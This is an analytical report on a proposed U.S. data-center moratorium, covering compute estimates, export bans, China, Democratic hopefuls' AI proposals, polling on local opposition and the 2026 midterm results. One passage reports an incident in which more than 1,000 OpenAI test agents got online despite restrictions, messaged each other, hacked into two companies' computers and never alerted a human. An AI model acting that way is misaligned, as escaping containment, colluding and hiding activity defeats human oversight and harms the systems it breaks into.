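*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest system at the time, had 200,000 AI chips and needed 300 MW. At that rate of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the moratorium bill's 20 MW threshold would be enough to run about 13,000 chips. Newer chips are faster but draw more power. Nvidia puts a rack of 72 GB200 chips at about 120 kilowatts, six times the level that the U.S. Senate version of the bill treats as a sign of AI hardware. With 15 percent added for cooling and other overhead, 20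 MW would run about 10,000 of these chips.

Ten thousand GB200 chips could train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest freely downloadable models of 2024, in about six weeks. Meta trained it on about 16,000 older chips and reports that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. The six-week estimate assumes that the GB200 chips would run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, roughly what Meta achieved with its chips.

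But Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs were growing at least fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would lead to a run 16 times as large as Llama's. A 20 MW site would need nearly two years to complete it. Colossus would keep running under a halt on new construction, and as it stood in March 2025, it could complete the same run in about three months.

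### What a halt would leave running

Companies could also move chips from serving users to training AI. If training takes about 20 percent of AI servers' power in 2030, as Berkeley Lab assumes, a typical company could double its computing power for training by taking a quarter of the chips that serve its users. It would lose business, but it might accept that if it thought it was close to a breakthrough.

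A halt would therefore probably limit the use of AI before it limited the most powerful models. The sponsors' two main worries are job losses and dangerous models. Companies would need a great many chips to replace workers with AI, and a halt would restrict those directly. But a single dangerous model might need only the chips that one company already owns.

Better methods would weaken the halt further. Another 2024 paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips could do after two years what would have taken eight times as many chips at the start.

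By a rough estimate from these figures, AI progress would continue at a bit less than half its former pace if a halt eventually stopped the growth in the size of training runs but didn't affect the improvement in methods. Training runs grow fourfold a year, which is two doublings, and better methods add about one and a half more. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers need computing power to find and test better methods, or smaller, if AI speeds up their work. It would also take time to appear while companies reassigned the chips they had.

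The estimate depends on the bill's ban on upgrades, because without that ban companies could keep replacing old chips with faster ones in the same buildings.

### Would companies build abroad?

Critics of a moratorium often say that companies would build in other countries instead. Some already build abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a 1,000 MW data center in Abu Dhabi. If Congress stopped construction only in the United States, projects like that would become much more attractive to companies.

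Most of the world's AI computing power is still in the United States, however. Pilz and colleagues put the American share at about 75 percent in March 2025, with China at 15 percent and all other countries at about 10 percent. Their data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the shares are approximate. But a company that moved abroad would find little spare capacity and have to build almost everything new.

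It would also need chips, which the bill's export ban is meant to block. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, so banning only shipments from American ports would achieve little. The bill also covers "reexport" from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. Existing export rules already reach many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the Commerce Department could probably apply the ban to chips made in Taiwan too.

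If it did, the Abu Dhabi project would get no more of these chips until the United Arab Emirates had AI laws like the ones the bill requires from Congress. The objection that data centers would move abroad is therefore fairly weak against the bill as written. It is much stronger against a national halt without an export ban, and stronger still against a pause in one state.

The ban would also cause serious problems. American chip designers would lose nearly all their customers for AI hardware at once, at home and abroad, and smugglers would have much to gain. Some countries might pass similar AI laws to regain access to the chips, as the sponsors hope, but they would have little reason to hurry before Congress had passed its own.

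### Would China gain?

American companies can buy advanced chips but struggle to find enough electricity for them. China builds power plants very quickly, and its main shortage is advanced chips, which it has trouble making. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Colossus alone had that many, and most of its chips were better than Huawei's.

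A construction halt would hold back the United States but not China. The export ban would hold back China too, probably more than current policy does. Beeton cites reports from November 2026 that the Trump administration had worked to transfer hundreds of thousands of the world's second most powerful chips to parties that supplied the Chinese military. If those reports are right, the administration has been easing China's worst shortage while accusing moratorium supporters of helping China.

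How long the American lead would last under a halt depends on how fast China could expand without imported chips. Based on 2025 shares, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China. If American capacity stood still, China would catch up in a little over two years if its capacity doubled every year, or in more than four and a half if it doubled every two years. So a halt could allow some time for negotiations, but it would be reckless to leave it in place indefinitely without an agreement.

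Sanders (2026) gave a further reply in September in *Pause AI Development NOW*, arguing that an AI that escapes human control would be "humanity's problem" rather than an American or Chinese one. If he is right about the danger, no country would gain by building such a system first. But a country could also gain a military or economic advantage from AI that stays under its control, and his argument doesn't address that possibility.

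Senator Warner, one of the moratorium's harshest critics, thinks the country can have stricter AI rules without a halt. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), he said the United States could strengthen safety without losing the AI race to China. Safety tests would delay American companies much less than a halt on construction.

### Sanders's call to halt the technology

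By late summer, Sanders was no longer relying only on opposition to data centers. Sanders (2026), a letter dated August 10, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development and quoted their companies' promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta had said in 2025 that they would stop if a model reached a critical level of danger without adequate safeguards. Sanders told them that AI had now reached that point.

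His main evidence came from OpenAI. The company had given AI agents extremely hard tasks and tried to keep them off the internet. More than 1,000 agents got online anyway, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and hacked into another company's computers, then into OpenAI's own. None alerted a human, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

On September 3 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The ban would cover systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments or can resist a shutdown, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate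 death penalty".

This bill fits Sanders's fears better than the data center moratorium does. It would apply to dangerous work in existing data centers, and companies could still build new ones for ordinary uses. OpenAI has already shown that a company can pause training without stopping construction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that it had temporarily paused some training, Axios reported. But officials can see a construction site more easily than they can tell what a company is training inside a finished building. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, they would need inspectors, records of large training runs and a workable test of when a system "surpasses" human intelligence.

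Sanders had quoted AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of the OpenAI incident, but Patel asked "pause to do what?" and argued that a pause could increase the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). That could happen if companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, then trained a far more powerful model as soon as it ended. A halt on data centers would at least prevent much of that hardware buildup. Neither a pause on AI development nor a halt on data centers would help much if nobody used the time to make AI safer.

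Sanders has not backed down. In a Senate speech after the midterms, he called AI a "national emergency" and said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

### The hopefuls after Coxon's resignation

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, he warned that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Beeton reports that within a day at least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, had responded to his post by calling for legislation. They included Pritzker, Kelly, Murphy, Van Hollen and Khanna.

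Khanna made the most detailed proposal. He wanted a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and airplanes, criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, and protection for whistleblowers. Later that month he planned a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

The second proposal fills a gap in the first. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The moratorium bill has the same gap. The law it demands from Congress would have the government review AI products before release, but would not necessarily cover what companies do with a model in their own laboratories.

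Buttigieg made the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation, but the two are regulated differently. Aviation regulators certify a type of aircraft, which resembles certifying an AI model. Nuclear regulators also license each reactor at its site, and a similar system for AI could require a safety license for any data center that trains the largest models. Buttigieg hasn't chosen between these approaches. In his June 2025 essay *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*, he had called the physical dangers enormous but mostly wanted more attention to work, wealth and daily life.

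Murphy accused AI companies of "a blind race to build a death machine first", but wanted a regulatory system that "allows the research to continue". His position is closer to Khanna's agency than to Sanders's pause.

Illinois, where Pritzker is governor, already requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans, undergo annual independent audits and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (2026), Pritzker asked Congress to use that law as its starting point and called for talks with adversaries as well as allies. But he rejected Sanders's ban on superintelligence, telling ABC that it wouldn't work because AI already exists (ABC News, *Gov. Pritzker*, 2026). That is a better argument against banning AI in general than against banning systems that nobody has built yet.

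In November, Pritzker came closer to linking AI regulation with data centers. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026) reported that his agenda for the new Congress put AI safety, privacy and data centers in a single federal framework. Combining them in one framework is different from stopping construction until Congress acts on AI.

Newsom signed two AI bills the day after Coxon resigned. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, but the office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that. So the bills mostly regulate auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both bills, and a software trade group opposed them because it feared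 a patchwork of state rules.

His administration went much further on November 18. Its recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include mandatory standards and independent testing during training and before release. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These powers would apply directly to incidents like OpenAI's, and none requires stopping a data center. But they are only recommendations, and Newsom is about to leave office.

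### What local opposition can do about AI

Local opposition can give people whose main concern is AI itself only limited control over it. A town can refuse a building or limit its power and water, but it has no practical way to decide which models a company trains there. By August, local governments had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion of projects, less than a tenth of what five technology companies were expected to spend in 2026 alone.

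Local fights could also help by putting pressure on politicians who might otherwise ignore AI and by forcing companies to disclose information. If a data center has to report its electricity use, outsiders can estimate how many chips it runs, much as in the 20 MW calculation. A national regulator would want that information to find the sites able to train the most powerful models. Disclosure rules could therefore serve both the neighbors and people who fear AI.

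Neighbors of a data center and people who worry about AI no longer have the same interests once a developer offers good terms. A neighbor who gets quieter fans, a new well and lower taxes may reasonably stop objecting. The people who worry about AI then lose an ally, and the company can train any model the law allows.

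## Does the opposition cross party lines and the rural-urban divide?

Most Democrats and most Republicans oppose building a data center near them, and rural residents oppose it at least as much as urban ones. Polls therefore support the first half of The Nation's thesis, but they give much weaker support to the idea that opponents want a national moratorium or would vote for a Democrat to get one.

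### Opposition to a data center nearby

In the Gallup poll that Cohen cites, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who strongly opposed it. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* gives the interview dates as March 2 to 18, 2026, but some accounts call the survey a May poll because Gallup published the results on May 13. Gallup copied the question from one it has long asked about nuclear power plants, which 53 percent opposed in the same survey.

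Fox News got a similar result in July. Voters opposed data center construction in their area by 40 points, or about 70 to 30 if nearly everyone took a side (Balara, 2026, *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers*).

Other polls found less opposition, partly because their questions differed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) put opposition at 61 percent among 1,320 adults surveyed between June 16 and July 19. Its respondents could say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter of them did. Annenberg's previous survey, which ended in March, found only 49 percent opposed, so the difference between the Gallup and Annenberg figures doesn't mean that opposition fell between March and July.

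Opposition has probably kept rising since. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found 57 percent of likely voters opposed on November 15–17, up from 52 percent in the summer.

People oppose data centers much less when pollsters describe them more favorably. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 voters that data centers power the internet for things like remote work, telehealth and streaming, and then found that 49 percent favored one in their community and 40 percent opposed it. Some of the opposition clearly depends on what people think the building is for. Still, most of the disputed projects are for AI, so Gallup's wording is closer to what a town has to decide.

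Democrats are more opposed to data centers than Republicans are in every poll that gives figures for both parties. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) gives Gallup's totals by party. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported a University of Texas poll of Texans, and the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026) reported a Politico poll that grouped people by their 2024 vote.

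| Poll | When (2026) | Location asked about | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | Local area | 75% | 63% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | Local area | 69% | 54% |
| University of Texas, in The Texas Tribune | Published June | Own community, Texas only | 71% | 44% |
| Politico, in Washington Examiner | Published July | Within 3 miles of home | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) |

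The national surveys by Gallup and Annenberg found that majorities in both parties oppose data centers. The Texas and Politico polls did not, and Texas Republicans were almost evenly divided, with 42 percent in favor. Gallup found 56 percent of Democrats strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans.

### Rural and urban opponents

Gallup found no meaningful difference in total opposition between cities, suburbs and the countryside. Opposition varied more by region. It was 76 percent in the Midwest and 75 percent in the South, but 63 percent in the West.

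In the Texas poll, 62 percent of rural respondents opposed data centers, compared with 56 percent in the whole state. This is surprising because rural America is heavily Republican, and Republicans are less opposed to data centers. If three-quarters of the rural respondents were Republicans, and everyone answered like other members of the same party, only about half of rural Texans would have been opposed. Rural Republicans in Texas are therefore probably a good deal more hostile to data centers than Republicans elsewhere in the state.

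A February survey of about 1,000 adults, reported by Investigate Midwest (2026), also found the most concern among rural residents. They worried most about electricity costs, then about the loss of farmland and the overuse of water. Seets and Radde found that two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, so many more rural residents may soon have a specific project to oppose.

Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports an April poll of 1,003 voters, plus extra interviews in counties where data centers were in dispute. The firm conducted it for Climate Power, a climate group that backs Democrats. In rural counties with such disputes, 46 percent of voters had an unfavorable view of data centers and 34 percent a favorable one. Nationally, slightly more voters had a favorable view than an unfavorable one. Views in urban and suburban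 counties with disputes were close to the national average, as were views in counties that already had data centers.

A public fight may turn rural people against data centers, but the poll can't show that. It counted counties as contested partly because opponents had been active in them, so it was likely to find more opponents there. The more informative result, from counties with existing data centers, suggests that having one somewhere in the county doesn't by itself make people hostile, though most residents of a large county live far from the site.

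### The local fights

Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opponents delayed or blocked in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The $130 billion is twice the total that McGuireWoods gave in August, which probably came from an older count.

Estimates of local restrictions differ even more. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports more than 530 counties and towns with limits or bans. Its count is roughly five times that of McGuireWoods, presumably because it includes milder zoning rules.

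Most of the opponents in national polls are not involved in a local fight over a data center. In a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, only 8 percent of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). More may live near one than the 8 percent Fortune inferred from this result, because people can easily live near a data center without knowing it, especially in cities, where most existing ones are.

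The people who fill a township meeting are therefore a small and unusual part of the opposition. They know about a particular site, and they can win by changing the minds of a few council members. A national poll gives little information about how many of them are Republicans.

In Ohio, which Trump has won three times, a Fox News poll found 65 percent opposed to data centers, according to Pluribus News. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that data centers "don't have a partisan friend" and that no issue had moved as fast in his 15 years of polling that state.

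### Do left and right object for the same reasons?

Opponents in both parties give mostly the same reasons. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults to explain their views in their own words. "Water" and "power" were by far the most common words among opponents in both parties. Republicans also used "environment", but much less often than Democrats did.

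Gallup asked a similar question in an April web survey. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or other uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic harm, such as higher bills. Most of the remaining answers were objections to AI itself.

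The Annenberg surveys also suggest that the backlash is mainly against the data centers themselves rather than AI. Opposition to local data centers jumped between the two surveys, but expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People who often used AI were more optimistic about it than people who never did, but 60 percent of the frequent users still opposed a local data center.

This is awkward for Ocasio-Cortez's bill, whose conditions mostly concern AI itself. But stricter AI rules also have cross-party support. In an Annenberg survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A candidate could address AI and data centers separately, as Pritzker and Newsom have.

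Opponents who share a complaint may still want different remedies. Global Strategy Group found that voters opposed a local data center by 9 points but supported one by 31 points if it ran on clean energy. The change came largely from liberals, Democratic women and college-educated voters. A majority of rural voters in disputed counties also supported the clean version, but they moved less. A farmer who objects to losing land, for example, may not be happier if the project comes with a solar farm. Climate Power, which wants more wind and solar power, had an interest in this result.

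Money might also divide opponents. The Virginia researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, rising to $50,000 among people with household incomes above $150,000, and 22 percent of all non-supporters wanted more than $1 million. Answers to a hypothetical offer are a poor guide to what people would accept, but many opponents seem willing to bargain. Paying $10,000 to each person in a parish of 20,000, like the one hosting Meta's Hyperion, would cost $200 million, about what Meta has promised there for infrastructure.

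### Opposing a neighbor and stopping construction everywhere

People can oppose a data center near their home and still want the country to build them. In an April poll by Global Strategy Group, respondents supported building data centers in the United States by 43 to 34 percent but opposed building them in their own communities by 44 to 35 percent.

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to support data center construction nationally but oppose it locally. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that about half of Republican voters supported construction nationally in April, while just over half opposed it locally. Fewer than a quarter of Democrats supported it nationally. Khanna's proposed right to refuse would suit both groups, since it would let Republicans block local projects without stopping those elsewhere. A national halt appeals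 mainly to people who think the country already has enough data centers.

But a moratorium polls better than these figures suggest. Milltown found that 49 percent supported one and only 16 percent opposed it, even though just 34 percent of the same respondents opposed a data center near their home. In Oregon, two-thirds of voters supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers, according to VanderHart (2026). The result was closer in a Morning Consult poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, where 45 percent said the country should stop building data centers and 38 percent said it should continue.

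Many supporters probably see a moratorium as a chance to write rules. Hochul's order in New York fits that idea, but Ocasio-Cortez's bill is open-ended, so support for a "temporary" ban can't be counted as support for her bill.

When asked to choose, more voters favor stronger rules for data centers than limits on construction. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI regulated, surveyed 2,202 voters in July for its *Data Center National Polling* (2026). Stronger rules and disclosure were the choice of 42 percent, while 29 percent chose limits on construction and 14 percent supported construction. The group's conclusion that voters prefer "guardrails" to moratoriums goes a little too far, because the survey made people choose between rules and limits, and a voter can want a pause until the rules are ready.

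Voters are also unsure about federal involvement. In a May poll, only 25 percent wanted the federal government to decide the rules on data centers, according to Napolitan News Service's *25% Want Feds Deciding Regulations on Data Centers* (2026). Yet 61 percent told the Rainey Center, a policy group, that Congress should turn the technology companies' voluntary pledge into law. People may dislike federal control in general but accept a federal law that protects them from higher bills.

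The most popular measures are the ones that most Democratic governors already favor. Global Strategy Group found 76 percent support for making data centers pay the full cost of their energy and grid needs. In an August poll reported by Columbia Gorge News, 68 percent said communities should be able to limit data centers that strain local resources. The mention of strain encouraged agreement, but those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by more than three to one.

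### How much the issue weighs with voters

Pollsters call an issue salient when it weighs heavily in people's votes, and an unpopular thing can have little salience. The national Marquette Law School Poll released on August 5 found continued opposition to data centers, but the top issue was inflation and the cost of living. In June, most Americans felt they didn't know a lot about data centers, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*.

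Electricity bills link the two issues, and higher utility costs were the most common worry about data centers in Global Strategy Group's poll. But voters in the same poll who said their bills were rising blamed oil and gas prices most, followed by foreign conflicts such as the war with Iran. A Democrat who talks about data centers may therefore be using a less familiar issue to raise one that voters already care about. That can work, but it makes it hard to tell which issue persuaded voters.

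Polls also found little evidence that voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans on data centers. In April, Global Strategy Group gave Democrats a 2-point advantage on the issue, with 46 percent trusting neither party or not knowing. The Rainey Center later found the parties tied at 38 percent. In July, by contrast, Democrats led by 11 points in the race for Congress, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*. That lead didn't yet come from confidence in their handling of data centers.

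General-election polls of the hopefuls can't fill this gap. If Ocasio-Cortez or Newsom leads Vance in such a poll, the result reflects views of Trump, prices, name recognition and many other factors combined. A useful test would present the same voters with a candidate who supports a moratorium and the same candidate without that position, and would include a Republican who also supports one.

### Republicans on the same ground

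Republican candidates who backed pauses made it harder for Democrats to gain from the issue. A Michigan voter who cared only about stopping data centers had little reason to prefer either Senate nominee, since both Mike Rogers and Abdul El-Sayed wanted a moratorium of some kind. In Pennsylvania, a voter with the same priority might well have chosen Stacy Garrity, whose "pause" went further than anything Shapiro offered.

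Republicans in Congress have moved much less. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports the magazine's ratings of every member's votes and public statements, from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties were close on the other four subjects, including safety and jobs.

The politicians are thus more divided than their voters. In the Annenberg poll, the two parties' supporters were 15 points apart but mostly on the same side, while on Newsweek's scale the average Republican politician and the average Democratic politician fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. This is the best evidence for The Nation's second claim, because it means many Republican voters who dislike data centers have representatives who promote them.

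The gap between the parties is less useful to Democrats than it looks because the scale includes public statements, which politicians can change quickly. Some governors and candidates for state office have already done so, perhaps because they deal with permits and angry townships while members of Congress deal more with Trump. The parties also differ less on who pays, and both voted overwhelmingly for the Ratepayer Protection Act in the House.

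### Will the issue become partisan?

Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, reported that opposition rose between January and July from 33 to 53 percent among Harris voters and from 26 to 33 percent among Trump voters. The gap between the two groups grew from 7 points to 20.

One would expect this if voters were starting to take their cues from party leaders. People who know little about a subject often adopt the view of politicians they trust, and most Americans say they know little about data centers. Trump's "let Data Reign" post has since given Republican voters a much clearer signal, but it came in late August, after that poll. Daron Shaw, a Republican pollster who works on the Fox News poll, warned in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) that opposing data centers was "a short-term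 win" and that attitudes toward AI were still fluid.

The counterargument is that people don't need a party leader to tell them about noise, a dry well or a higher bill. A Republican farmer who learns of a proposed campus next door has better information than a social media post would provide. The Texas figures support this, since rural Republicans there seem to have resisted the national party's enthusiasm for data centers. Republican opposition also rose in the Politico poll, though more slowly.

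Both effects could operate at once. People far from any project would follow their party, while those near one would judge the project itself. Republican opposition would then shrink in national polls but survive in places like Archbald, where it can still block a data center. As construction spreads through the countryside, more Republicans would live near a project and judge it rather than follow their party.

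Climate Power has advised Democrats to distinguish themselves more sharply from Republicans on data centers. The group sent a memo to the party's campaign committees and to "pretty much everybody" discussed as a 2028 candidate, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash*. The memo's main message is that "Trump and Republicans have given AI data centers a blank check." It recommends three principles: technology companies pay their own way, data centers run on clean energy, and communities get a real say. It leaves room for Democrats to disagree about a moratorium.

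Axios pointed out that many Republicans, including the White House, also say companies should pay. Climate Power responds that "Trump owns the party's position", whatever individual candidates promise. That argument is reasonable for now, since Global Strategy Group found that voters distrust Trump on the issue by 21 points, but it will be harder to make in 2028, when he won't be on the ballot.

The memo's message could also weaken the coalition that The Nation hopes for. If Republican voters hear that opposing a data center means opposing Trump, some will decide they don't mind the data center. The issue would then be more clearly associated with Democrats, but they could win fewer Republicans with it. In a town with a Republican council majority, opponents of a project may do better if the 2028 hopefuls stay away.

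## Did opposing data centers win votes in 2026?

Critics of data centers won almost everywhere on November 3, 2026, but Democrats did too, which makes it hard to tell how many of the critics' votes came from opposing data centers and how many from a national wave. The issue probably helped Democrats a little, especially in counties with a project nearby. Nobody has shown that it decided any of the biggest races.

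### A Democratic landslide

By November 6 Democrats had won 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) called this the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Democrats had also gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans.

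Of the 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stricter rules for data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The count is by Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local disputes over data centers, and appeared in an Associated Press (AP) report carried by KSL.

These figures are a better guide to what the governors may do than to why they won. If 32 of 34 winners favored stricter rules, they almost certainly include Republicans, and several losing candidates favored stricter rules too. About 20 of the winners did not endorse a ban or moratorium.

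*The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 47 winning candidates for Congress had backed a federal moratorium, including 17 who flipped seats to the Democrats. It doesn't give the number of supporters who lost, so we can't tell from it whether supporters did better than other Democrats. The party gained more than 40 seats in the House alone, and many of its candidates would have flipped seats whatever they said about data centers.

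### The statewide races

Data centers were most prominent in Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate and a former senator, called for a moratorium and ran advertisements describing the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, as "the face of data centers in Ohio". Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) notes that Husted had supported tax breaks for data centers as lieutenant governor, so the attack had some basis. Brown won by about five points, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026).

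Republicans were worried before the vote that data centers would hurt their candidates. In August their Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee also wrote that campaigns could not fix "the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy", according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. It had an interest in blaming technology companies for its candidates' troubles, but its warning is more persuasive than it would have been after the election.

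In Texas, which had not elected a Democratic governor since 1990, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott after promising an immediate halt to new data centers. James Talarico won a Senate seat after making a milder proposal to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner since 1986. He told the AP that his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory because ranchers everywhere feared for their water. Candidates can misjudge why they won, but his explanation is plausible because water matters more to an agriculture commissioner's voters than to most.

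In one of the biggest upsets of 2026, Annie Andrews, a Democrat, unseated Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina with advertisements about "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek, the advertisements also portrayed Graham as a puppet of Trump who cared more about his data center than about the cost of living. Voters who disliked Trump or high prices had reasons to respond even if they had no opinion on data centers.

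Abdul El-Sayed made the issue central to his Senate campaign in Michigan. Two months after OpenAI and Oracle broke ground on a huge campus in Saline Township, he held a rally in front of it and said officials should approve no more until there were federal guardrails (Keith, 2026, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*). He narrowly won the August primary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. One of his last stops before the election was Ypsilanti Township, where residents are fighting a project by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. But his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also supported a moratorium, so El-Sayed's victory is little evidence of how a critic of data centers would do against a supporter.

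In some races the Republican took the harder line on data centers. In Wisconsin, David Crowley won the Democratic primary for governor against Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who was tougher on data centers. Under pressure from his Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, he stopped opposing a moratorium and supported abolishing the state's tax exemption for data centers. In Pennsylvania, Shapiro won reelection without supporting a pause, although his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, supported one.

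Abbott, who had once recruited data centers, also turned against them and paused approvals in August. Rogers, Tiffany, Garrity and Abbott, all Republicans, lost despite opposing data centers. Voters may not have believed them, or may have cared more about other issues.

### Georgia's utility commission

The five elected members of Georgia's Public Service Commission regulate the state's utilities. Democrats won two seats in special elections in 2025, after data centers' effect on electricity bills became a contentious issue. In November 2026 they kept both and won a third, giving them control for the first time since 1996, as Ruddock reports. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had called for a pause on data center construction, won the governorship.

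The commission races are better evidence than most because the commissioners' main job is to decide what utilities can charge. A voter who blamed data centers for a higher bill could vote against the officials who had approved it. The first two victories also came a year before the 2026 landslide. But voters angry about their bills had a reason to replace the commissioners even if they didn't blame data centers.

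### The local ballot measures

Ballot measures let people vote on data centers without choosing a party, and critics won nearly all of them. Reports give different counts of the measures, mainly because they cover different periods.

| Source | Period covered | Measures | Won by critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonatesta, for Ballotpedia | November 3 | 41 in 10 states | 40 |
| McCauley, for Ballotpedia | January 1 to November 13 | 47 | 46 |
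| Montminy | All of 2026, including three votes due in December | 50 in 13 states | Not yet complete |
| Lundry | November 3 | 47 in 10 states | 46 |

*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) names every place that had a measure, so the totals can be checked. Voters in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin decided 41 measures on November 3. Six earlier votes, including some in Michigan and New Hampshire, bring the total to 47, which matches *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Arkansas, which had two votes scheduled for December, is the thirteenth state. Hollis, Maine, later added a December vote, so the total for the year should be 51. Ruddock's "thirteen states" is therefore correct for the whole year, but only ten states voted on election day.

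Lundry's 47 covers only November 3, so the match is a coincidence. His count comes from a separate tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which lists six more measures than Ballotpedia. At least three of the six were in Maine, where Redbud lists seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia lists only four measures of any kind. Both list 21 measures in Ohio, as does *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

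The lists need careful reading. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) mentions that one of the Kansas measures on Ballotpedia's list banned a type of battery storage. Slade and colleagues describe all 47 measures as moratoriums and say that all but one "passed", but only seven on Lundry's list were moratoriums, and in 13 contests critics won by voting down a proposal, such as a rezoning. Slade and colleagues also say that 77 percent of all votes favored restrictions, but that seems to be Lundry's median result. His figure for all votes combined is 73 percent.

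Opponents of data centers won by large margins. They averaged 81 percent of the vote in advisory votes on whether to have data centers, 79 percent on specific projects, and 71 percent on bans above a size limit, usually 25 MW. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn four rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88 percent of more than 10,000 voters favored restrictions.

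Rules that never mentioned data centers did much worse, averaging 51 percent. Critics lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture but are less interested in procedures. Some voters may also have disliked zoning or extra paperwork for other businesses.

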